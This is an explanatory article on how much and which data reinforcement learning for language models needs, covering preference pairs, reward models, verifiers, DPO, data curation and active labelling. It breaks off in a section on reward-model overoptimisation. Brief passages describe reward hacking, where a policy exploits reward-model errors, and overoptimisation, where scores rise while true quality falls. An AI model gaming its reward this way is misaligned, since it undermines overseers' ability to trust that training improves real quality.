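# How much data reinforcement learning for language models needs, and how to choose it

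## What counts as data in preference training and reinforcement learning

Developers first train a large language model, a type of neural network, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. This stage, pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge but does not train it to respond to requests in a particular way. Developers therefore train it further, and much of that later training uses reinforcement learning. The model generates a response, some procedure scores it, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. A prompt is a question or instruction the policy receives, and a rollout is one response it generates during training.

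The score usually comes from a reward model or a verifier. A reward model, used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a second network that predicts which responses people would prefer. A verifier, used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), is a program that checks the response, for instance by matching its final answer against a known one. A figure such as "30,000 examples" could refer to prompts, comparisons or rollouts, and in a single training run the numbers of each can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

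### One prompt through RLHF

OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). One of the paper's example prompts asks for a short story about a bear that goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. No program can mark such a story right or wrong, so the training has to rely on judgement.

The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations of good responses. For the next stage, labellers ranked between four and nine model responses to each prompt. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, also called comparisons, which consist of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that because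 the label is only relative, a model can still learn from a pair when both responses are wrong or both are right.

The reward model turns these labels into a numerical score r(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

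Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the loss

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l the rejected one, and 𝔼 the average over the pairs. A pair costs 0.31 when the preferred response leads by a point and 1.31 when it trails by a point, so the largest corrections come from pairs that the reward model puts in the wrong order.

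Reinforcement learning starts only now. The policy receives a prompt and generates a new story, one that no labeller has read. The reward model scores it, and the update shifts the policy towards responses with higher scores. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where π is the policy and π_ref a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the responses.

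InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. People had instead labelled the comparisons used to train the reward model, though a model can make these comparisons too. For the helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek had one of its earlier models judge each pair of responses four times, with the order of the responses randomised. It kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference in score.

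### One problem through RLVR

Some prompts have an answer that can be checked, such as "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" The policy generates several attempts, and the verifier extracts the final answer from each. An attempt that ends in 24 earns a reward of 1, and any other answer earns 0. For code, the verifier runs tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, introduced the name RLVR for this method and describes it as the RLHF objective with a verification function in place of the reward model. Only problems that can be checked reliably can serve as data, so DeepSeek's set of 26,000 maths problems left out proofs, whose correctness was difficult to determine.

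The policy update needs more than the raw reward. It needs the advantage, meaning how much better a rollout scored than expected, and the two common algorithms differ in where the expectation comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which InstructGPT used, trains an additional network, the value model, to predict the reward. It also clips each update so that the probability of a response cannot change too much at once. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive, and it has to make a prediction at every token although the reward usually arrives only at the last one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the clipping and drops the value model. It samples a group of G rollouts on the same prompt and compares each with the rest:

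$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts at the divisor problem are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, the numerator is zero for every attempt. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, but the policy still learns nothing from the reward in such a zero-variance group. A problem's pass rate, the share of the policy's rollouts on it that are correct, therefore affects how useful the problem is.

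The choice of algorithm is separate from the source of the reward. Tulu 3 used PPO with verifiers, while DeepSeekMath used GRPO with a learned reward model. But the algorithm does affect how many responses are sampled. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO runs often use far more responses per prompt because a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other responses to the same prompt.

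### Training on pairs directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses preference pairs but skips both the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues began from the fact that the KL-penalised objective has a known best solution: the reference model's probabilities, reweighted by e^(r/β) and rescaled to sum to one. Turning that relation around expresses the reward through the policy, as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry formula the two responses share a prompt, so that awkward term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

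$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with most weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. Basic DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs and generates no rollouts.

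### Five ways to count

"Amount of data" can therefore refer to at least five quantities. For example, a developer might train a policy on 1,000 maths problems, making 25 passes through the set and sampling 8 rollouts per problem on each pass.

| Quantity | One unit | In this run |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | Two responses and a label | None; a verifier supplies the reward |
| Unique prompts | A distinct question or instruction | 1,000 |
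| Responses per prompt | A rollout in one visit to a prompt | 8 |
| Passes over the set (epochs) | One visit to every prompt | 25 |
| Total rollouts | A scored response | 200,000 |

The run makes 25,000 prompt uses and produces 200,000 rollouts. A single pass over 25,000 different problems would give the same totals, but it would require writing or collecting 25 times as many problems. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) expresses total data as unique data times a reuse factor, which is 25 here.

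The numbers of prompts and rollouts differ widely in published runs. InstructGPT used 31,000 unlabelled prompts to generate 256,000 rollouts, about eight per prompt. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the variant of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, used 32 questions per step with 16 rollouts each, for 10,400 steps. That comes to roughly 333,000 prompt uses and 5.3 million rollouts. The rollout counts aren't directly comparable either, because the length limits differed. InstructGPT capped responses at about 1,000 tokens, whereas R1-Zero allowed up to 32,768 and, late in training, twice that.

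Thirty-six preference pairs from one prompt are a poor substitute for 36 pairs from different prompts, because pairs from one ranking share responses and overlap heavily in what they teach. InstructGPT's reward model learned from 33,000 prompts with 6 to 36 pairs each, which makes at least about 200,000 comparisons before the removal of ties. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, fitting the training pairs at the expense of new ones. Keeping each prompt's comparisons together in one batch fixed this.

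Changing one count often changes another. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) varied the number of responses per prompt from 1 to 16 and enlarged the batch in proportion, which kept the number of updates constant. A run with 16 responses per prompt therefore used 16 times as many rollouts as a run with one. Any gain in such a comparison comes from sampling more responses to the same prompts, which takes more compute, and is weak evidence about how best to allocate a fixed number of rollouts.

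### Why a repeated prompt is not a repeated text

Each pass over a prompt in reinforcement learning yields new training material, whereas a second pass over a document in pretraining repeats the same tokens. The developer supplies only the prompt and the means of scoring, and the policy generates the text. On the second pass over the divisor problem, an updated policy generates eight new attempts, perhaps with a different mistake or a shorter route to 24, and the verifier scores them.

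In RLHF, the reward model learns from fixed pairs of responses, and InstructGPT's overfitted quickly when trained for more than one epoch. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, commonly makes many passes over the same data, and Tulu 3's RLVR experiments made about 13 passes over a set of 7,473 problems. But repeating problems adds no topics or techniques beyond those the problems already call for, and once the policy answers a problem the same way every time, further rollouts add little. In RLHF, extra rollouts also give the policy more chances for reward hacking, which means exploiting errors in the reward model.

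Each rollout also provides little information for its length. A verifier that returns 1 or 0 gives at most one bit for a whole response, even one of thousands of tokens, whereas pretraining provides a target at every token. Token counts are therefore a poor way to compare how much a model could have learned from pretraining and from reinforcement learning.

Preference pairs can also become outdated, because as the policy changes, its responses drift away from those that the labellers compared. Lambert describes a working assumption among practitioners that the best pairs are "on-policy", meaning that their responses come from the current model or a close relative. One variant of the DeepSeekMath procedure addresses the drift by generating new reward-model data from the latest policy and mixing in 10% of the older data.

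### How researchers measure the result

Reward-model accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. Guessing gets 50%, and disagreement between people keeps the achievable accuracy well below 100%. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Its reward models came close to that rate, predicting the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of other labellers with 69.6%.

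Best-of-N uses the reward model without training the policy. The policy generates N responses, and the researcher evaluates only the one the reward model scores highest. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher accuracy on its test also gave larger best-of-N gains in maths and code. Accuracy is less closely tied to the results of reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concluded that benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training, because the outcome also depends on the training set-up. A study that measures only reward-model accuracy or best-of-N performance therefore does not show that more preference data improves the trained policy.

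Benchmark accuracy, the share of a fixed set of test problems that the policy solves, measures the policy directly. Tan and colleagues report it as a "test loss" equal to one minus accuracy. The score depends on how answers are sampled. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training when DeepSeek averaged over single attempts. The trained model reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer among 16 attempts. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so each counts for 3.3 percentage points. Open-ended requests such as the bear story have no answer key, so researchers ask people or another model which of two policies responds better.

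The last measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by generating n attempts, at least k, and counting the c correct ones:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all wrong. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, the estimate of pass@5 for that problem is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The formula assumes that the n attempts are independent samples from the model. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against counting the test cases within a single submission as attempts.

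Chen and colleagues tested the code model Codex, which solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt each (pass@1) and 70.2% with 100 (pass@100). They point out that pass@k is equivalent to choosing the best of k attempts with an oracle that has the unit tests, which no reward model can match in general. Reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 steeply while barely changing pass@100 if it makes correct answers more frequent on problems that the starting model already solved occasionally.

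## How reward models improve with more and cleaner preference pairs

Early measurements showed slow, steady gains from extra preference data. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the comparisons added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy on held-out pairs, so eight times as many comparisons added a little over three points. Each doubling of the model's size added about 1.8 points. Meta's *Llama 2* report (2023) tracked accuracy as labellers delivered weekly batches, more than a million comparisons in total. Accuracy had not levelled off by the end, and larger reward models reached higher accuracy with the same data.

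Both groups tested their reward models on pairs similar to the training pairs. Later work has tested whether more data also helps with the unfamiliar responses that a reward model has to score in RLHF.

### Fifteen million pairs from forum votes

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, instead of paid labels. For each question, the researchers drew two replies with different net votes and treated the one with the higher net vote as preferred. They trained reward models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on the resulting 15 million or so preference pairs, using each pair once.

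They chose StackExchange after a trial with 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward-model accuracy, a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model scored 84.4% after training on StackExchange, 77.0% after training on Reddit and 69.0% after training on Quora. Training on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3%, so the model carried over much of what it learned about good answers from mathematics to other subjects.

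The main experiment measured the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets from outside the forum. On adversarial tests, where the worse response reads well but contains a planted error or strays from the question, the loss fell as a power law at all three model sizes. Under a power law, each doubling of the data cuts the loss by the same proportion, so each doubling brings a smaller absolute gain than the last.

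On objective tests, where one response is verifiably correct, extra data helped only if the model was large enough. The 1.5B model improved on none of the six tests. The 7B model improved slightly on simple Python problems and instruction following, but its loss rose on harder code problems and graduate-level science questions. The 72B model improved on all six.

The results were different on the subjective tests, where the reward model had to predict which of two open-ended responses people or GPT-4 had preferred. More training data did not reduce the loss at any model size, and the 72B model did no better than the 7B one.

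Wang and colleagues suspected that style was the cause. Raters often favour long responses with headings and bullet points, and the reward models relied less on these features as training went on. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of held-out forum pairs in which the preferred reply was longer, but on only 57% of those in which it was shorter. Accuracy then stayed level on the first group and rose with the logarithm of the data on the second. A model that lost its bias towards length would therefore score lower on a test set whose labels favour longer responses.

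To check this, they predicted each test label from the reward model's score gap D together with a set of style differences Z:

$$R = \alpha D + \beta^{\top} Z$$

Z includes length and the numbers of lists, headings and bold phrases. Fitting α and β to the test labels adjusts every reward model's scores to the raters' style preferences, so the remaining differences between models reflect content. The correction had a large effect on results for GPT-4's labels and for votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare anonymous models. After the correction, the 72B model overtook the 7B model on the human labels but stayed slightly behind on GPT-4's.

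The curves against training data remained flat, however. Style can explain why the larger model had looked no better, but not why extra pairs brought no gain. Results on HelpSteer2, which trained annotators labeled under written guidelines, also suggest that style does not explain the lack of gain. The style correction hardly changed these results, yet more forum data did not improve predictions of the HelpSteer2 labels either. Wang and colleagues leave the question open but suspect other conflicts between forum votes and raters' tastes.

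A best-of-256 test supports the idea that the choice of judge matters. Arena Hard and AlpacaEval both use an LLM to judge the selected responses. On Arena Hard, where the judge is told to value concise answers, scores kept improving until the reward model had trained on about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge is told only to pick the output that is better from a human perspective, the 72B reward model reached its best score after 0.6 million.

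The result on subjective tests shows only that additional StackExchange votes stopped helping to predict other groups' judgements. More labels from those groups might still have helped.

Training on forum data first also improved results when the reward model was later fine-tuned on ordinary preference data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 72B model on the roughly 7,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, with and without the forum stage. The forum stage raised accuracy at picking correct maths solutions from 69.9% to 77.2%. With 800,000 pairs of fine-tuning data the gain was smaller, from 79.4% to 83.0%. The team also used reward models trained with and without the forum stage to train a 32B policy with GRPO. The policy scored 64.5 on an in-house coding benchmark with the forum stage and 56.6 without it. Its maths scores were 62.4 and 60.1.

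### New questions or more solutions

WorldPM varied the number of pairs but not how they were spread over prompts. Hou and colleagues tested the effect of that spread on maths questions. In one series, they trained reward models on 5, 10, 20 or 40 sampled solutions to each of 11,000 questions. In the other, they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, starting from an eighth of the set. Some runs in the two series therefore had the same number of examples, such as the 55,000 from either 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each or 1,375 questions with 40 each.

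Among training sets of equal size, the one with more questions always produced the better reward model. Hou and colleagues tested each reward model by having it choose among 4 or 64 solutions to each problem from MATH-500, a competition-maths benchmark, and the advantage was larger with 64 solutions. Performance rose almost linearly as they added questions, up to the full 11,000.

The study did not test why new questions help more than extra attempts at the same ones. A plausible explanation is that forty attempts at one question tend to repeat a handful of mistakes and share one correct answer. A reward model can do well on them by memorising that answer, which is useless on the next question. With eight times as many questions, memorising works less well, so training is more likely to teach the model to check the reasoning.

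The experiment is only a partial guide to preference data, because its solutions were labelled right or wrong instead of being compared with each other, and all the questions were mathematical. It also treated every example as equally expensive. Another solution to an existing maths question needs only computing time, because a program can mark it, while a new question needs a reliable answer. When people have to judge every response, the case for new prompts is even stronger, because a second comparison on an old prompt takes about as much labour as a first one on a new prompt.

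### What wrong labels cost

The effect of label noise depends on whether the errors are random. Suppose people prefer one response with probability p, and a share ε of the labels is then flipped at random. The recorded preference rate is

$$p_{\text{recorded}} = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p$$

If 20% of labels are flipped at random, a response that is truly preferred 70% of the time wins only 62% of comparisons. Its lead over an even split shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the smaller lead with the same confidence takes about (20/12)², or 2.8, times as many labels. More data can make up for random errors but not for a consistent bias, such as a liking for long answers, because the reward model only learns the bias more firmly from additional labels.

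Wang and colleagues found no consistent advantage to training on pairs with wide vote margins, although narrow margins might seem noisier because one more vote could reverse them. They trained separate models on pairs with gaps of 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and at least 11 votes. The model trained on the smallest gaps scored lowest on RewardBench (79.9%, against about 85% for the largest) but highest on RM-Bench (75.2%, against 71.1%).

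Filtering with an existing reward model also gave mixed results. Removing pairs that a strong reward model ranked differently from the votes raised the RewardBench score of a model trained on Quora data from 69.0% to 85.4%. For StackExchange, which moderates its content more strictly, the score rose only from 84.4% to 84.9%.

They then trained a model only on StackExchange pairs where the filter's ranking strongly contradicted the vote. It scored 15.8% on RewardBench, far below chance, so reversing its choices would have scored 84.2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that filtering makes a new reward model copy the filter's preferences, and they argue for keeping the contradictory pairs as real human preferences. But the result doesn't show whether those votes were real preferences or mistakes, because selecting pairs by one model's ranking will reproduce that ranking in either case. Only people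 can determine whether the votes were mistaken.

### How Skywork cleaned 40 million pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) built its process around human checking. The company Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, and more than 99% of the pairs contained prompts or responses written by language models. Simply pooling such datasets did not work well, as a reward model trained on all the popular open ones averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 for a model trained on the best single dataset.

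The curation began with a seed set of 80,000 pairs. For each pair, language models described the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what the user would want, and how to judge that pair. Human annotators then chose the better response. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and have code run, and they could consult language models but not let them decide. The human-verified pairs formed a gold set for validation, and the LLM-labelled pairs formed a silver set for training.

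A cycle of training, retrieval and labelling followed, which the team ran eight times:

1. The team trained a reward model on the silver set and tested it on the gold set.
2. For each gold pair, an automatic search found similar pairs in the unverified pool. If the model gave the human choice a probability p of 0.5 or less, the search returned eight. Otherwise it returned 8(1 − p), rounded up, so a pair at 60% brought in four new ones and a pair at 95% only one. New labels therefore went mostly to the kinds of pair that the model got wrong.
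3. A group of language models labelled the retrieved pairs. Each prompt included up to eight similar pairs with their human labels as examples. The models saw the responses in random order, and the team combined repeated judgements within and across models.

The cycle produced about a million pairs. A second stage processed the remaining tens of millions without further human labels. If a pair's existing label matched the preference of the best reward model so far, the label stayed. Otherwise, the guided language models labeled the pair again. The team also trained a gold reward model on human-verified pairs alone, and kept a pair if its label matched the preference of the gold model and that of either the language models or the best reward model. This left 26 million of the original 40 million pairs. In a test on random samples, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models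 kept and 92% of those they reversed. For two older reward models used together, the figures were 71% and 60%.

Liu and colleagues trained reward models on different versions of an earlier 16-million-pair collection to separate the effect of cleaning from that of quantity. The table shows average benchmark scores as the data accumulated over the eight cycles.

| Data used | Seed set | After cycle 1 | After cycle 4 | After cycle 8 |
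|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no curation | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by LLMs and a reward model, no human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Same, with rejected pairs reversed and reused | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage left the reward model no better than the seed model. With curation, an 8B model trained on about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of the collection, outperformed the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. More data still helped once the labels were good. The finished 8B model, trained on all 26 million curated pairs, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the older 70B model. An experimental version that also used discarded pairs with their preferences reversed reached 88.6.

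Reversing rejected pairs helped only when human labels guided the selection. Without human labels, reversing them changed the score after the eighth cycle from 74.2 to 74.5. Reversing a rejected pair is useful if its label was wrong, but a filter that can't detect wrong labels also reverses correctly labelled pairs.

Liu and colleagues also compared labelling methods within the first cycle. Plain LLM curation added 0.1 points, which could be chance, and human curation added 2.3. Giving the LLMs retrieved human examples added 0.9 over plain LLM curation. The paper describes the baselines for these gains inconsistently, so the order of the methods is more reliable than the exact differences.

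The improvement from human annotation depended heavily on the information and tools annotators had. The seed model scored 71.0. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4. Those who also had descriptions of each pair raised it by 1.1, and those with search engines, language models and the full protocol raised it by 3.2. Unaided annotators also agreed with the gold labels less often than guided language models did (81% against 93% on objective pairs). That comparison somewhat favours the guided models, because the gold labels came from the same tool-assisted process.

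Each human label cost between $0.10 and $0.70. Fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which implies a total of roughly 100,000.

The improvement carried over to reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B policies trained against the new 8B reward model averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 for those trained against Skywork's earlier 27B reward model. Qwen2.5-7B policies averaged 52.3 with the new reward model and 49.0 with the earlier one.

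These results are more compatible with WorldPM's than the two papers' advice suggests, because the papers used different data and filters. Wang and colleagues started with relatively clean votes from a moderated forum and filtered them with off-the-shelf reward models, of a kind whose scores matched human judgments only moderately well in Skywork's test. Liu and colleagues had mostly machine-generated data and a filter built from new human labels. Filtering also helped with the data from Quora, the noisiest of WorldPM's three forums.

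Skywork's survey of open datasets also helps to interpret the flat subjective curves. A reward model trained on about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes predicted Arena preferences with 67.1% accuracy, and one trained on a set of about 100,000 reached 69.4%, the highest of any single dataset. A 7B WorldPM model trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs reached 62.8% on the same kind of vote. The base models differed, and training on votes from the test site gives an obvious advantage. Even so, labels from the population whose preferences matter seem far more useful than a larger number from elsewhere.

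### Choosing pairs by reward gap

Developers who train with DPO often have no human labels, so they sample several responses to each prompt, score them with a reward model, and pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that sampling more responses did not improve this data, even though the best response should get better with more samples. When they raised the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200 for four Llama and Mistral models, results on AlpacaEval 2 fluctuated or declined, with the clearest decline for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

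The rejected response caused the problem. Xiao and colleagues treated the rewards for each prompt as normally distributed and picked seven responses: the minimum, the maximum, and those nearest the mean and one and two standard deviations either side of it. They trained each of the four models separately on each of the 21 possible pairings, producing 84 policies.

In most cases, the best pairing combined a preferred response two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected response two standard deviations below it. With this pairing, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than with the usual method of pairing the best response with the worst. Length control adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers. When the rejected response was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was 34.6%.

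The model seems to learn too little from pairs at either extreme. When both responses were near the top of the range, the training loss barely fell, which suggests that the model couldn't tell them apart. Best-against-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss but weaker policies, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to overfitting. In 200 draws from a normal distribution, the lowest is typically about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean. A response that bad may have some glaring fault, and learning to avoid it helps little in choosing between two reasonable answers.

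Their practical rule is to choose the preferred response from all the samples but the rejected one from only five. With this rule, drawing more samples did improve the policy, up to a point. The lowest-scoring of five responses only roughly approximates the ideal, since on average it falls only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean.

### When difficult pairs do harm

A large reward gap usually makes a pair easy to rank. To identify difficult pairs, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured validation loss. They split a dataset in half at random, trained a model with DPO on one half and computed its loss on each pair in the other. They swapped the halves and repeated the whole procedure three times. A loss above 0.69 means a model trained on similar data still ranks the pair in the wrong order. The difficulty ranking was stable across runs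 and closely matched the order in which models learned the pairs during training.

They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two public datasets. Leaving out the most difficult 40% or 50% of pairs produced better policies than training on all of them. On the larger dataset, the difficult pairs lowered overall win rates by 9.4%. Once the difficult pairs were removed, ordering the rest from easy to difficult made little difference. Selective DPO, which trains only on the easier pairs, raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9–16% over standard DPO.

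Gao and colleagues attribute this to the model's limits. The best share of the smaller dataset to keep rose from 64% for the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for the one with 14 billion, so the larger model could use more of the difficult pairs. WorldPM's objective tests showed a similar pattern, with the 72B model learning from data that did not help the 1.5B model.

Difficult pairs might instead do harm because they are mislabelled. To test this, the team reversed the labels of the most difficult 40%, and performance did not recover. This shows only that wrong labels were probably not the majority, because if 30% had been wrong, reversing all of them would have left 70% wrong. Label noise may well contribute, particularly since the harm was greater in the dataset already known to contain wrong labels.

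Skywork's retrieval step selected pairs that its reward model got wrong, and it still improved the model. The crucial difference is that Skywork relabelled these pairs before training on them, while Gao and colleagues kept the original labels. Gao and colleagues were also training policies rather than a reward model. A pair with a high loss is worth checking again, or dropping from DPO if nobody can check it.

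### Asking for the most useful labels

Active learning chooses which pairs to label during collection. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats this as experimental design, choosing queries to make the estimated reward model as accurate as possible within a fixed labelling budget. In the Bradley–Terry model, the label has variance p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response is preferred, so it is least predictable when the two responses have equal scores. This seems to favour pairs on which the reward model is undecided.

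A reward model may predict a probability near 50% because it has not learned enough to rank the two responses, in which case a label is informative. It may also do so because the responses are about equally good, in which case people will disagree and a single label is close to random. Active learning methods try to distinguish these cases by training several reward models, or several output layers on one model, and measuring how much their scores differ.

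Even then, the least certain pair may not be the best one to train on. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared ways of choosing two responses from a pool written by 30 language models. Their reward model gives each response a mean score r and an uncertainty u. One established method, InfoMax, picks the pair whose predicted outcome is most uncertain. Their own DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap under favourable assumptions:

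$$\arg\max_{j \neq k}\ \sigma\big((r_j + \beta u_j) - (r_k - \beta u_k)\big)$$

Here β is the weight given to uncertainty. Suppose responses A and B have scores of 2 and −1, each with an uncertainty of 0.2, while C and D both score 0.5 with an uncertainty of 1.5. With β = 1, the probability that C beats D could be between 5% and 95%, so InfoMax chooses that pair. DeltaUCB chooses A and B because their optimistic gap is 3.4, compared with 3.0 for C and D. If C were slightly more uncertain, it could enter the chosen pair, so DeltaUCB still explores. A second new method, double reversed Thompson sampling, draws random scores from the model's estimates and pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest.

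The two gap-seeking methods did better than InfoMax and the other established approaches, both for training reward models and for fine-tuning policies. They matched or beat fixed selection methods with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. This agrees with Xiao and colleagues' finding that small gaps make poor DPO data, and it casts doubt on uncertainty as a goal in itself. The methods reduce labelling but not computing, because each prompt still required responses from the whole pool. A large language model supplied all the labels, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the methods work when people disagree.

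Other recent results on active selection are mixed. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) derives a bound on the number of labels that depends on the difficulty of the particular problem, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. Its algorithms improved on existing ones in both reward-model accuracy and best-of-N. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested active selection on simulated control tasks instead of language. Active selection often helped when a program supplied perfectly consistent labels, but when the labels came from a crowd of human annotators, no active method beat the same method with random selection.

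Disagreement between annotators may explain that failure, because most selection rules treat every label as coming from the same source. The statistical review describes methods that choose the annotator as well as the comparison. These methods are only a partial answer because, according to the review, the approximations behind them have been little studied for deep networks.

The cost of a label also affects which comparisons to collect. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) considers comparisons built around the best of N candidate responses. It recommends a larger N when scarce human annotators limit the number of comparisons, so that each one is of higher quality, and a smaller N with more comparisons when a language model can label cheaply. The paper may understate the human effort. It estimates that finding the best candidate takes about log₂N pairwise judgements,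 but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes N − 1 judgements in total. With 16 candidates, that is 15 judgements instead of 4.

Skywork's reward model barely improved with plain LLM labels but did improve when human examples guided the LLM's labeling. Buying a larger number of cheap automatic comparisons is therefore worthwhile only once some human-checked pairs exist to guide them.

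## How much improvement a given number of comparisons can support

A more accurate reward model is useful only if training against it improves the policy, and that improvement has a limit. A reward model trained on a finite number of comparisons overrates some responses, and any method that selects for high scores will also select for those responses. As optimisation continues, the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses levels off or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

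### Quality rises, then falls

Using human labels to track true quality throughout an optimisation run would be too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead. They defined true quality as the score given by this "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, the one with the higher gold score was labelled as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each small reward model, using either best-of-N or PPO, and recorded the gold score along the way.

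They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N they used a formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}_N = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. The formula gives 5.9 nats for choosing the best of 1,000 responses and 10 nats for choosing the best of 60,000. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) later showed that the formula is in general an upper bound and is exact only in idealised cases.

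With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

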